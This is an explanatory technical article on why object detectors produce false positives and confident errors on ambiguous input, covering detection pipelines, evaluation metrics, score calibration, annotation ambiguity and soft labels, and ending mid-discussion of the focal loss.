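# False positives and confident errors in object detectors under ambiguous input

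## How an object detector works and what counts as a false positive

An object detector finds and names things in images. It returns a list of detections, each consisting of a box, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged a student's hand holding a crisp packet as a gun, with a probability of 90 per cent according to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). According to The Banner, the state's inspector general for education concluded that the movement, position and angle of the hand had set off the alert, and not the packet alone.

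An error like this is a false positive, but researchers use that term for several different things. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a detector produces its list of detections.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

An image enters the detector as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. A neural network passes the grid through a stack of layers, each of which combines neighbouring values using weights set in training. The output is a coarser grid, the feature map, where each position holds a few hundred numbers, or features, that summarise a patch of the image. Training produces these features by adjusting the weights until the features separate the labelled objects from everything else. A feature that responds to dark, elongated shapes near a hand will therefore do so whether or not the shape is a weapon.

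The next steps are easiest to follow in an older design, which *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced. For an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, the feature map has about 60 by 40 positions. At each position the network starts from nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which gives roughly 20,000 candidate regions. For each candidate it outputs four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor, plus an objectness score, which estimates whether the region holds an object from any of the detector's classes or only background, meaning anything outside those classes.

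The score for a region also depends on its surroundings. In the two networks that Ren and colleagues tried, each position draws on a window 171 or 228 pixels across, which takes in the area around a small object. The largest anchors, at 512 by 512 pixels, extend well beyond this window, so the network normally has to infer the extent of a large object from partial evidence. Ren and colleagues remark that it can still do this roughly when only the middle of the object is visible.

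Most of the 20,000 candidates cover the same few objects, so the detector removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) describe its two steps in *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*. NMS first discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Then, wherever two boxes of the same class overlap by more than a set amount, it discards the lower-scoring one, repeating until no such pair remains. In Faster R-CNN, a first round of suppression leaves about 2,000 regions, and the top 300 go to a classifier, which gives each region a probability for every class and for background and adjusts the box once more. A last round of filtering and suppression follows.

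Non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares boxes only with one another, not with the image. If the detector predicts thirty overlapping boxes for a gun that is not there, NMS removes twenty-nine and keeps the one with the highest score.

The final step is to apply the operating threshold, the confidence score below which the deployed system discards detections. Zhao and colleagues show that a badly chosen threshold produces many false positives or many missed objects. The right value also depends on the purpose. Their best benchmark result with YOLOv8, a popular detector, came from a threshold of 0.001, which keeps almost every detection, too many for a guard watching a monitor to use.

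### Two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, in which one part of the network proposes regions and another classifies them. One-stage detectors, of which the YOLO series is the best known, are faster because they skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes across the whole feature map in a single pass. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent YOLO model with two modes. The dense mode produces 8,400 candidates, each with four numbers for the box and one score per class, and uses non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates. The default mode returns at most 300 detections and doesn't need NMS, because training matches each labelled object to exactly one candidate, but it is slightly less accurate than the dense mode.

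DETR popularized the idea of one prediction per object. It is built on the transformer, a network that uses learned attention weights to relate every part of the image to every other. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, note that DETR always makes 100 predictions per image, however many objects there are, so in most photographs it has to classify most of them as background. Early versions were slow, but RT-DETR, by Zhao and colleagues, runs in real time, at 108 frames per second on a common graphics chip. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that earlier transformer detectors picked their starting candidates by classification score alone, and so let in candidates with a confident label but a poorly placed box.

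These differences have a limited effect on false positives because none of the three families has an output for "cannot tell". Each candidate either gets a high score for a known class or is treated as background, which in YOLO means low scores for every class.

### Counting right and wrong detections

Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its output with boxes that human annotators have drawn. They compare boxes using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

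Take a photograph in which annotators have boxed three people, A, B and C, each box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A detector returns four boxes of that same size, all labelled "person". Its box for C sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 20 × 100 = 2,000 square pixels and jointly cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,000 = 6,000, so

IoU = 2,000 / 6,000 ≈ 0.33.

IoU is a stricter measure than it sounds. If the detector's box is the same size as the annotators' box and covers half of it, the IoU is only a third.

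The usual matching rule appears in Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for diagnosing detection errors. A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and an IoU above a threshold, normally 0.5, with a labelled object that no other detection has claimed. Any other detection is a false positive. A labelled object left without a match is a false negative. Sorted by score, the four detections come out like this:

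| Score | What the box covers | IoU | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Person A, 4 pixels off | 0.82 | True positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.90 | A coat on a hook | 0 | False positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | Person B, 10 pixels off | 0.60 | True positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.40 | Person C, 20 pixels off | 0.33 | False positive | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, here 2 out of 4. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, here 2 out of 3. The misplaced box for Person C counts as a false positive, and Person C also counts as a false negative.

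An operating threshold of 0.5 would remove the misplaced box and raise precision to 2/3 without lowering recall. Only a threshold above 0.90 would remove the coat, but it would also remove person B, leaving perfect precision and a recall of 1/3. Raising the threshold enough to remove a confident false positive also removes any correct detections with lower scores.

Average precision (AP) condenses the whole table into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, the precision at each level of recall is the best that the detector achieves at that level or any higher one. In the example, precision is 1 over the first third of the recall axis and 2/3 over the second third. The detector never reaches the last third, which contributes nothing:

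AP = (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 0) = 5/9 ≈ 0.56.

If the coat had scored 0.30, AP would have been 0.67. Lowering its score from 0.90 to 0.72 would not have changed AP, because scores affect AP only through their order. Researchers usually average AP over all classes. On COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, they also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. At a threshold of 0.65, the box on person B also becomes a false positive, because its IoU is only 0.60.

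False positives are easier to examine than false negatives because a missed object has no box, score or features. For that reason, *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), which estimates the chance of error for each box, leaves misses out of the estimate and counts them separately.

### What a false positive can be

Bolya and colleagues sort errors into six types, based on class and IoU with the labelled objects. A detection with the right class but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error. A well-placed box with the wrong label is a classification error, and a box that is both poorly placed and wrongly labelled is a separate type. Extra boxes on an object already found are duplicates. A detection whose IoU with every labelled object is below 0.1 is a background error, and the sixth type is the missed object. They weigh each type by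 calculating how much AP would rise if all errors of that type, and no others, were corrected. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) applies this method to a detector tuned to small objects in drone photographs, and reports 10.2 points for misses and 6.4 for background errors, the two largest remaining sources of error.

Misplaced and duplicate boxes are easy to recognise this way, and for many purposes they hardly matter. If a box half off person C sets off an alarm, the alarm is still responding to a person. These errors matter a good deal, though, for a system that counts people or a robot that has to grasp something. Geometry doesn't help with the background category, because that category mixes at least four situations that have little in common.

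In the simplest kind of false positive, the detector reports an object where there is none. For example, it reports a person in a patch that anyone can see is just shadow or foliage.

Lookalikes are real objects of some other kind, such as the coat in the example and the hand at Kenwood. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) studies a medical case in which ordinary blood cells are mistaken for parasites. How such an error is counted depends on the list of classes. Reporting a dog as a person is a classification error if annotators have labelled the dog. If no one has labelled mops, a mop reported as a person is counted as a background error.

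Depictions and reflections raise a different problem, because the pixels may be clear. Bolya and colleagues ask whether annotators should label a mannequin or an action figure as a person, and an object's reflection as the object. The answer depends on the use. A shop counting its customers wants to exclude mannequins, while an archivist searching film stills for human figures may want to include them. Annotators need a rule, and the wording of the question affects what they report. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people recheck the pedestrians in KITTI, a set of street scenes for driving research. Splitting "Is the object a pedestrian?" into separate questions about whether it was a real human and what it was doing reduced the ambiguity but required twice as many answers.

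Finally, the detector may be right and the annotators may have missed something. Bolya and colleagues looked at the 100 most confident background errors that one detector, Mask R-CNN, made on COCO, and traced 50 of them to bad annotations. That is a small sample from a single model, but later work also suggests that annotators miss many objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowds of annotators relabel four standard datasets and found 40 per cent more objects in the COCO images and 60 per cent more in KITTI.

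Those percentages include many tiny objects, and the KITTI figure also includes regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new annotators largely agreed, the missing labels amount to 7.3 per cent of the original total on COCO and 2.4 per cent on KITTI. The ranking of detectors barely changed under the new labels, so the missing labels have little effect on comparisons between models. They matter more when estimating how often a detector reports objects that aren't there, especially at high confidence, because a correct detection of an obvious but unlabelled person is counted as a false positive.

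### Three sources of difficulty

The kinds of false positive are defined by what was in front of the camera, not by why the detector got it wrong. Three causes account for many of these errors.

Input is ambiguous when the image does not show clearly what is there, and careful people would disagree or decline to say. For example, a figure eight pixels tall at the edge of a car park at dusk might be a person or a bollard. Under domain shift, the classes stay the same but fog, night or a new camera makes the conditions different from those in training. An out-of-distribution object belongs to none of the detector's training classes. Huseljic and colleagues give the example of a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a detector trained to recognise only cars and pedestrians. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the detector may either give such an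 object one of its existing labels or ignore it. Only the wrong label is a false positive, although ignoring the sheep could be just as dangerous.

More training data helps with domain shift and out-of-distribution objects. In both cases, the image may contain everything needed for a correct answer, but the detector has not been trained on enough similar examples. Labelled images of cars in fog teach it what cars look like in fog, and labelled images of sheep make sheep a known class. More data cannot eliminate the problem, because there will always be objects missing from the training set.

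More training data helps less when the input is ambiguous. Suppose that 60 per cent of all image regions showing a particular dark smudge contain a person. The best score any detector can compute from the smudge is then 0.6, and ten million more training images would only bring its estimate closer to that figure. A detector that always reports "person" will be wrong in 40 per cent of cases, and one that never does will miss a person in 60 per cent. Statisticians call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric. Reducing it requires new information about the scene, such as the next video frame or an image from a longer lens or a thermal camera.

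It can be hard to tell whether a region is ambiguous. The best available test is to ask many people. In the 2026 relabelling, Penquitt and colleagues collected at least eleven answers per object, let annotators choose "can't solve", and recorded the spread of answers as a soft label, a set of probabilities in place of a single class. The test is imperfect because annotators who saw a suggested class tended to accept it on some of the datasets, and because a network might in principle detect a faint signal that people overlook.

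These causes can also occur together. A detector trained on daytime pictures and installed in a dark street faces a domain shift, which training on night-time images will reduce. Sensor noise may also have obscured the outline of a distant figure, and training on night-time images will not recover it, however many are used.

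## How weak evidence becomes a high confidence score

A detector can give a high confidence score to a distant figure partly obscured by sensor noise. One reason is that the network's last step converts an unbounded total of evidence into a number between 0 and 1. Another is that the detector scores thousands of candidates per image and shows only those with the highest scores.

### From logit to confidence score

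For each candidate box, the final layer multiplies the features by a set of weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total is the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative, and each class has its own. YOLO and many other one-stage detectors convert each logit z separately, using the sigmoid function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 2.2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.11) ≈ 0.90. A logit of 0 gives 0.50, and −2.2 gives 0.10. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a moderate amount of evidence raises the score most of the way to 1. Increasing the logit from 0 to 2.2 adds 0.40 to the score, while increasing it from 2.2 to 4.4 adds only 0.09.

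Faster R-CNN and DETR use the softmax function, which makes the classes compete for a fixed total of 1:

score for class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the only classes are "person" and "background". Logits of 5.2 for person and 3.0 for background give a person score of 181 / (181 + 20) ≈ 0.90. Logits of 2.2 and 0.0 give 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. Logits of −3.0 and −5.2 also give 0.90, even though both are negative. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. Training with softmax doesn't fix that level either, so the level is at best a rough guide to how much evidence the network has.

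With 80 classes plus background, a person logit of 2.2 would give a score of only 0.10 if the other eighty logits were zero. But training usually pushes the logits of irrelevant classes well below zero, so in most cases only two or three classes affect the score much.

### When evidence for and against cancels out

Sigmoid scores lose information in a similar way. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, treats each feature as evidence that supports one answer or the other with some weight. On this reading, the logit is the total weight for "person" minus the total weight against, and the score depends only on that difference.

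To recover what the score leaves out, Denœux uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which extends probability by allowing part of a belief to stay uncommitted. Applied to the question of whether a region shows a person, the formulas give these values:

| Weight for | Weight against | Score | Belief in "person" | Belief in "not a person" | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
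| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 12.2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A featureless patch and a region full of contradictory features both score 0.50. Similarly, one of the two scores of 0.90 comes from slight evidence with nothing against it, and the other from a great deal of evidence, nearly half of it against the detection.

These extra columns are not easy to extract from a working detector. Denœux assumes that the features are independent pieces of evidence, which overlapping image features rarely are. Training also determines only the sum of the model's constants, not how that sum is divided among the features, so the two totals depend on a further assumption.

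Neither the sigmoid nor the softmax outputs the uncommitted share, which is the closest value in the table to "cannot tell". Softmax scores must add up to 1, so the softmax divides the full total among the classes and background even when a region has no useful features. Sigmoid scores can all be low at once, but that means background. A score of 0.5 can't represent "cannot tell" either, because it is also the correct score for a familiar kind of smudge that is a person half the time.

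### Background and the unfamiliar region

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) describes the two ways detectors represent background. Faster R-CNN and DETR have an extra background class with its own logit. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, treats each prediction as a choice between object and background, so a low score means background.

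In both designs, the network learns about background from the walls, roads and foliage in its training images. The boundary it learns between background and labelled objects also divides combinations of features that never occurred in training, so every new region is classified as one or the other.

A detector whose training images contained no mops might give a mop leaning against a wall a weak "person" logit of 1.4, because the mop is upright, narrow and topped by something like hair. The mop doesn't look much like a wall or a bush either, so the background logit might be −0.8. The gap between the logits is 2.2, which gives "person" a softmax score of 0.90. The mop's resemblance to a person accounts for 1.4 of that gap, and its failure to resemble familiar background accounts for the other 0.8, more than a third.

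A sigmoid detector can reach the same score without a background logit. Suppose the constant for "person" is −4.6, so that a region with no relevant features scores 0.01. If the mop's shape and texture add 6.8, the logit is again 2.2. The absence of arms and legs lowers the logit only if the network has learned features that treat it as evidence against "person". Training images with mops labelled as background would make the network more likely to learn such features.

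### What the ReLU argument proves

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large class of networks also assigns high confidence to inputs that, unlike the mop, resemble nothing in the training data.

The argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A unit is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function.

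Multiplying any input by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can't leave one and return to it later, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit, and its softmax score approaches 1.

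For example, suppose that in the last region the logit for "person" is 0.3α + 1 and the logit for background is 0.1α + 2. The gap is 0.2α − 1. At α = 5 the two classes score equally. At α = 16 the gap is 2.2 and "person" scores 0.90, and at α = 28 it scores 0.99, although increasing α only makes the input values larger and adds no evidence of a person.

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make scores less extreme, doesn't prevent high scores on such inputs, because a larger α restores them. Rejecting low scores doesn't help either, since these scores are high. Hein and colleagues also show that some classifiers avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, an older design, each training example influences only nearby inputs, so the classes get almost equal scores on inputs far from all the training examples.

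The theorem doesn't establish that a detector will make confident errors on real photographs. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and multiplying them by a large factor takes them outside it. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. The theorem also doesn't determine which class gets the high confidence score. In a detector, that class could be background, which would produce no false positive. The proof covers networks with convolutional, fully connected and residual layers, but not the attention layers in transformer detectors such as DETR.

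The experiments in the same paper come closer to real images, although they use classifiers with no background class. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs of those objects, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. An even split between the ten classes would have given 0.10. A network trained on handwritten digits had a lower average confidence on noise, at 0.46.

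Hein and colleagues also multiplied random noise by α, as in the theorem, raising α until each network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median α ranged from 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers, and most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range. When they clipped those values back to the range, the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident about at least 98.7 per cent of the images. So limiting pixel values doesn't prevent extreme confidence, even though the proof doesn't apply under that limit.

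Training the CIFAR-10 network to score every class equally on noise images reduced its confidence on noise to 0.10. Its confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects. The second result matters more for a security camera, which records many unfamiliar objects and very little pure noise.

Evidence also suggests that unfamiliar inputs often make networks more cautious. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets with various changes between training and use. The more the new data differed from the training data, the closer the outputs came to a constant. That constant was roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

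Kang and colleagues traced this drift to the size of the features. Unfamiliar images matched the patterns in the later layers' weights less well, so the signal shrank as it passed through the network and the built-in constants dominated the output. They found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and don't claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

Their classifiers had no background class. In a detector, almost all training candidates are background, so the same drift should lead towards "background". Huseljic and colleagues found results consistent with this when they ran Faster R-CNN and DETR on images containing none of COCO's 80 classes. Both detectors predicted only background, with high probability. But the analysis covered only the labelled objects and the predictions that overlapped them, so it would not have included a confident detection elsewhere.

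The two sets of findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues increased the size of the input numbers, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern and kept the numbers in their usual range. Even in Hein and colleagues' results, average confidence was lower on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones, though still far above an even split. Averages also reveal little about rare errors. If a detector correctly dismisses 9,999 unfamiliar regions as background and gives another a score of 0.90, its average object score is low, but it still raises a false alarm.

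### Choosing the highest of thousands

Rare errors matter because a detector has so many chances to make one. A YOLO model divides the image into three grids, one for each of three scales, and makes at least one prediction per cell. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Neural Network* (2024) gives a total of 3,549 cells for an image 416 pixels wide and high. At 640 pixels the grids measure 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20, which accounts for the 8,400 candidates in YOLO26's dense mode:

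6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400.

Suppose that the image contains no objects of interest, and that each candidate has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the operating threshold. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^8,400 ≈ 0.08.

Although the classifier is right about 99.999 per cent of background candidates, about 8 per cent of empty images would yield a false positive. To reduce that to one empty image in a thousand, each candidate's chance of producing a false positive would have to be about 1 in 8.4 million.

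Some detectors for small targets in infrared images build this multiplication into their decision rule. *Deep-NFA* (2023) estimates how likely plain background is to produce a response as strong as the one observed, and multiplies that probability by the number of pixels tested. A detector that accepts only responses for which this product is below a limit ε should raise at most ε false alarms per image on average. *A Contrario Paradigm for YOLO-based Infrared Small Target Detection* (2024) applies the same idea to whole objects when training a YOLO detector. The guarantee depends on how accurately the statistical model describes the background, and a car park is harder to model than an empty sky.

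Real candidates are not independent, because neighbouring cells draw on overlapping parts of the image and apply the same weights. A pattern that triggers one cell therefore tends to trigger the next. *YOLO* (2022), which visualises YOLOv4's output grids, found that up to four cells respond strongly to the same object and predict similar boxes. As the image shifts by a few pixels, the strongest response moves from one cell to its neighbour.

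This dependence changes how the passing candidates are distributed but not their average number, which is 8,400 × 0.00001 = 0.084 per image in the example. If they always came in groups of four on the same spot, only about 2 per cent of empty images would have any, and non-maximum suppression would reduce each group to a single detection.

The chance of passing also depends on what is in the scene. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) counted "person" detections in scenes that contained no people. For three detectors that take their classes as typed words, 63 to 79 per cent of these false positives fell on people's belongings. For a fourth detector, GLIP, only about 6 per cent did.

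An average false positive rate can be misleading for a particular camera. A detector monitoring a bare corridor might produce no false positives for months, then one in every frame after someone hangs up a coat.

Keeping only the highest-scoring box also inflates the reported score. Suppose thirty candidates cover the same ambiguous shape, and the evidence justifies a logit of 0.2, or a score of 0.55. Each candidate is in a slightly different position, so its logit is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of thirty such errors is about 2.0 on average, so the box that survives non-maximum suppression has a logit of about 2.2 and a score of about 0.90. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring candidates share much of their error.

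### How post-processing changes what a score means

Huseljic and colleagues measured the effect of this selection on Faster R-CNN by comparing scores with outcomes before and after the usual filtering and suppression. The version they tested makes 1,000 predictions per image. A detector is underconfident if detections with a score of, say, 0.6 are right more than 60 per cent of the time, and overconfident if they are right less often.

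Before post-processing, a version of the detector with two object classes, giraffe and elephant, gave scores that were too low for both animals and too high for background. After post-processing, the animal scores were overconfident and the background scores were underconfident.

Post-processing changes the proportion of correct detections at each score, even though it doesn't alter the scores of the detections it keeps. Suppose that 100 raw boxes all score 0.6. Eighty of them lie on ten giraffes, eight to each, and the other twenty lie on separate patches of background. At this stage 80 per cent of the boxes are correct, so 0.6 is too low. Suppression then removes duplicates, leaving one box per giraffe but all twenty background boxes. Now 10 out of 30 are correct, so 0.6 is far too high.

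Huseljic and colleagues counted matches differently before and after post-processing, which adds to the contrast. They allowed several raw boxes to match the same object, because a raw Faster R-CNN produces duplicates by design, but allowed only one match per object after post-processing.

The effect of post-processing on calibration error, which summarises the gap between scores and outcomes, depends on how the error is measured. Across the probabilities for every class, the error rose from 0.077 to 0.140 after post-processing for the two animals, and from 0.011 to 0.036 for all 80 COCO classes. For only the top class in each prediction, post-processing slightly reduced the error for the animals and for a set of ten traffic classes, but increased it for all 80.

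DETR doesn't use non-maximum suppression, but its scores for giraffes and elephants were also overconfident. Its calibration errors were lower than those of post-processed Faster R-CNN on all three sets of classes, largely because most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Few were in the middle range, which contributed much of Faster R-CNN's error.

### The same score on boxes of different sizes

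The meaning of a score also varies within one detector. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with outcomes for three older detectors on COCO, grouping the detections by position, width and height. The mismatch between scores and outcomes varied with each of these properties. For the detector R-FCN, it grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement first appears to a car's camera.

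A correction based only on the score can hide this variation. For SSD, an early one-stage detector, such a correction reduced the overall mismatch to about 1.3 percentage points. When Küppers and colleagues also sorted the detections by width and height, the same correction lowered the mismatch only from 11.4 to 10.7 points. The overall mismatch was small because scores that were too high for some boxes and too low for others had averaged out. Corrections that took box size into account lowered the size-sorted mismatch to as little as 4.7 points.

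Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, asked whether the variation with box size also lowers average precision (AP). They proved that expected AP is highest when detections are ranked by their true chance of being right. If a score of 0.7 means an 80 per cent chance for boxes of one size and a 60 per cent chance for another, ranking by score puts some detections above others that are more likely to be right.

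To test this, they sorted each class's boxes by size and fitted a separate correction to each group. Their first attempt lowered the AP of CenterNet, a one-stage detector, from 40.1 to 35.7, because it replaced ranges of scores with single values and so lost the order within each range. A smoother correction raised AP by up to 0.6 points, but it did little for larger models and nothing for the two detectors with separate proposal and classification stages. Gilg and colleagues suggest that this separation makes a box's size less likely to influence its score.

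The bias also appeared on the detectors' own training images, so unfamiliar scenes can't be the only cause. It lowered AP more when Gilg and colleagues ran CenterNet on enlarged and reduced copies of each image and pooled the results, a common way to improve accuracy. Correcting each copy's scores before pooling raised AP by 0.48 points, compared with 0.13 for correcting them afterwards. Pooled detections are ranked together by score, so those from a copy whose scores run too high are ranked higher than they should be.

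The bias can matter even when the gains are only half a point, because an operating threshold, unlike AP, depends on the values of the scores. With a threshold of 0.8, a camera might accept boxes of one size that are right 85 per cent of the time and boxes of another size that are right 60 per cent of the time, and the guard at the monitor would see the same score on both.

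## Why training and benchmarks do not teach detectors to abstain

A detector learns its scores from labels that rarely record doubt. An annotator who sees a dim upright shape in a street scene usually has to box it as a pedestrian or leave it as background. Training then moves the detector's score for that shape towards 1 or 0, and the standard benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

### One label for a doubtful shape

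Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The standard loss for a yes-or-no class is cross-entropy. For a score p,

loss = −log(p) if the label is "pedestrian"

loss = −log(1 − p) if the label is background.

For a labelled pedestrian, a score of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51, a score of 0.90 gives 0.11, and a score of 0.99 gives 0.01. The loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, even if the pedestrian is only a dim shape in the image.

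Training can still produce moderate scores in principle. If the network can't tell a hundred smudges apart and 60 of them are labelled "pedestrian", the average loss is lowest at a score of 0.6. But a large network can often memorise its training images and fit each label separately. Many datasets also keep only the majority answer. If six out of ten annotators would call each smudge a pedestrian, a majority vote labels all hundred as pedestrians, and the loss is then lowest at a score of 1. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) attributes the problem to how datasets represent disagreement, since networks can already output intermediate probabilities, and argues for training on the annotators' vote shares.

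Annotators often disagree in the same conditions that are difficult for detectors. When Penquitt and colleagues rechecked KITTI's pedestrians in 2025, the annotators disagreed most about figures that were distant, poorly lit or partly hidden in crowds. In 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian boxes, the recheck also found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes, even without counting the smallest figures and the "don't care" areas. It found 85 original boxes that did not contain a pedestrian, and boxes like these train the detector to produce false positives.

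Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, tested what happens when the most doubtful examples are absent from training. They used EuroCity Persons, a large set of street scenes, and measured ambiguity by how people would answer the question of whether a shape is a human being. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "?", for those who could not say. With n answers in total,

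ambiguity = 1 − (1 − n_? / n) × 2 × |n_yes / (n − n_?) − 1/2|.

Eleven "yes" answers give an ambiguity of 0. Six "yes", three "no" and two "?" give 1 − 9/11 × 2 × |6/9 − 1/2| ≈ 0.73. If everyone answers "?", the ambiguity is 1.

EuroCity Persons has only one label per object, so Schwirten and colleagues used a model to predict how annotators would have answered. They trained one pedestrian detector on all the data and another without the examples that scored 0.65 or more for ambiguity. The second detector had higher precision and slightly lower recall, whether or not the test images included ambiguous pedestrians. After examining the errors, Schwirten and colleagues concluded that ambiguous training examples contribute to false positives.

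The second detector also did better on the benchmark's main measure, which weighs missed pedestrians against false positives per image, except on people who were 40 to 80 per cent hidden. Ambiguous examples often show people standing behind something, so removing those examples left the detector with fewer partly hidden people to learn from. The experiment suggests that some false positives come from labelling weak evidence as a definite person, but it covers only one class and one detector design, and its ambiguity values are predictions.

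Better images would not settle every case. Under a common rule, a cyclist waiting at a traffic light is a pedestrian if one foot is on the ground and a rider otherwise, but the foot may be out of sight. Schwirten and colleagues point out that adding rules eventually causes new errors, because annotators can't remember them all.

### Soft labels and ignore regions

A soft label keeps the votes. If 60 per cent of annotators answered "pedestrian", the loss becomes

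−0.6 log(p) − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6 even for a single image. Memorising the label then produces a score of 0.6 instead of 1.

Good soft labels take a lot of work to collect. In the KITTI recheck, getting eleven answers to a single question took about 38 seconds of work per box, and the full procedure, with about 48 answers, took 125 seconds. The results matched expert opinion well, and boxes that experts rated "maybe" had an average soft label of 0.48.

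In their 2026 relabelling of four datasets, Penquitt and colleagues found that training on soft labels slightly improved the match between detectors' scores and human doubt. They attribute the small gain to loss functions designed for hard labels. When ordinary detectors' predictions matched an object in COCO, between 25 and 75 per cent of the predicted probability, depending on the detector, would have had to move to another class or to background to reproduce the annotators' votes.

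A standard detector has no output equivalent to an annotator's "can't solve" vote. One COCO object received a soft label of 0.19 for "cup", 0.07 for "bottle" and 0.73 for "can't solve". Training a standard detector on this object means assigning the 0.73 to background, sharing it among the known classes or leaving the object out. All three options discard the "can't solve" votes.

Properly excluding a doubtful object from training requires an ignore region, where the detector is not penalized for any score. KITTI's "don't care" areas can serve this purpose. If annotators delete the label instead, the region counts as background, and training penalizes the detector for reporting what may be a real object.

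Noizet, Xu and Bonnifait (2024), in *Automatic Image Annotation for Mapped Features Detection*, compared the two treatments while training a detector to find the bases of street poles. They labelled the images with three automatic methods. Where the methods disagreed, the researchers either dropped the label or covered the spot with a black square. The squares raised recall by more than 10 per cent but slightly lowered precision among the most confident detections. Dropping the labels had apparently trained the detector to miss poles.

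An ignore region doesn't train a detector to abstain. It removes the penalty for both high and low scores, so the score the detector later gives a similar region depends on what it learned elsewhere.

Detectors can also learn to omit what annotators leave unlabelled. Penquitt and colleagues tested RT-DETR, fine-tuned on KITTI's original labels, against both those labels and new ones that cover many small objects and the "don't care" areas. Its AP was 78.5 per cent on the original labels but only 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which was not fine-tuned on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook RT-DETR, although detector rankings were generally stable. RT-DETR had probably learned to leave out the objects that KITTI's annotators had left out, and so withheld detections according to the dataset's labelling conventions rather than the strength of the evidence.

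### Which background examples count

Very few of a detector's candidate locations contain labelled objects. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) describes one-stage detectors that evaluate about 100,000 candidates per image, with around a thousand background candidates for each one on an object. Each easy background candidate adds only a small loss, but together these losses can outweigh the loss from all other candidates.

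Their remedy, the focal loss, multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the answer improves:

focal loss = −(1 − p_t)^γ × log(p_t).

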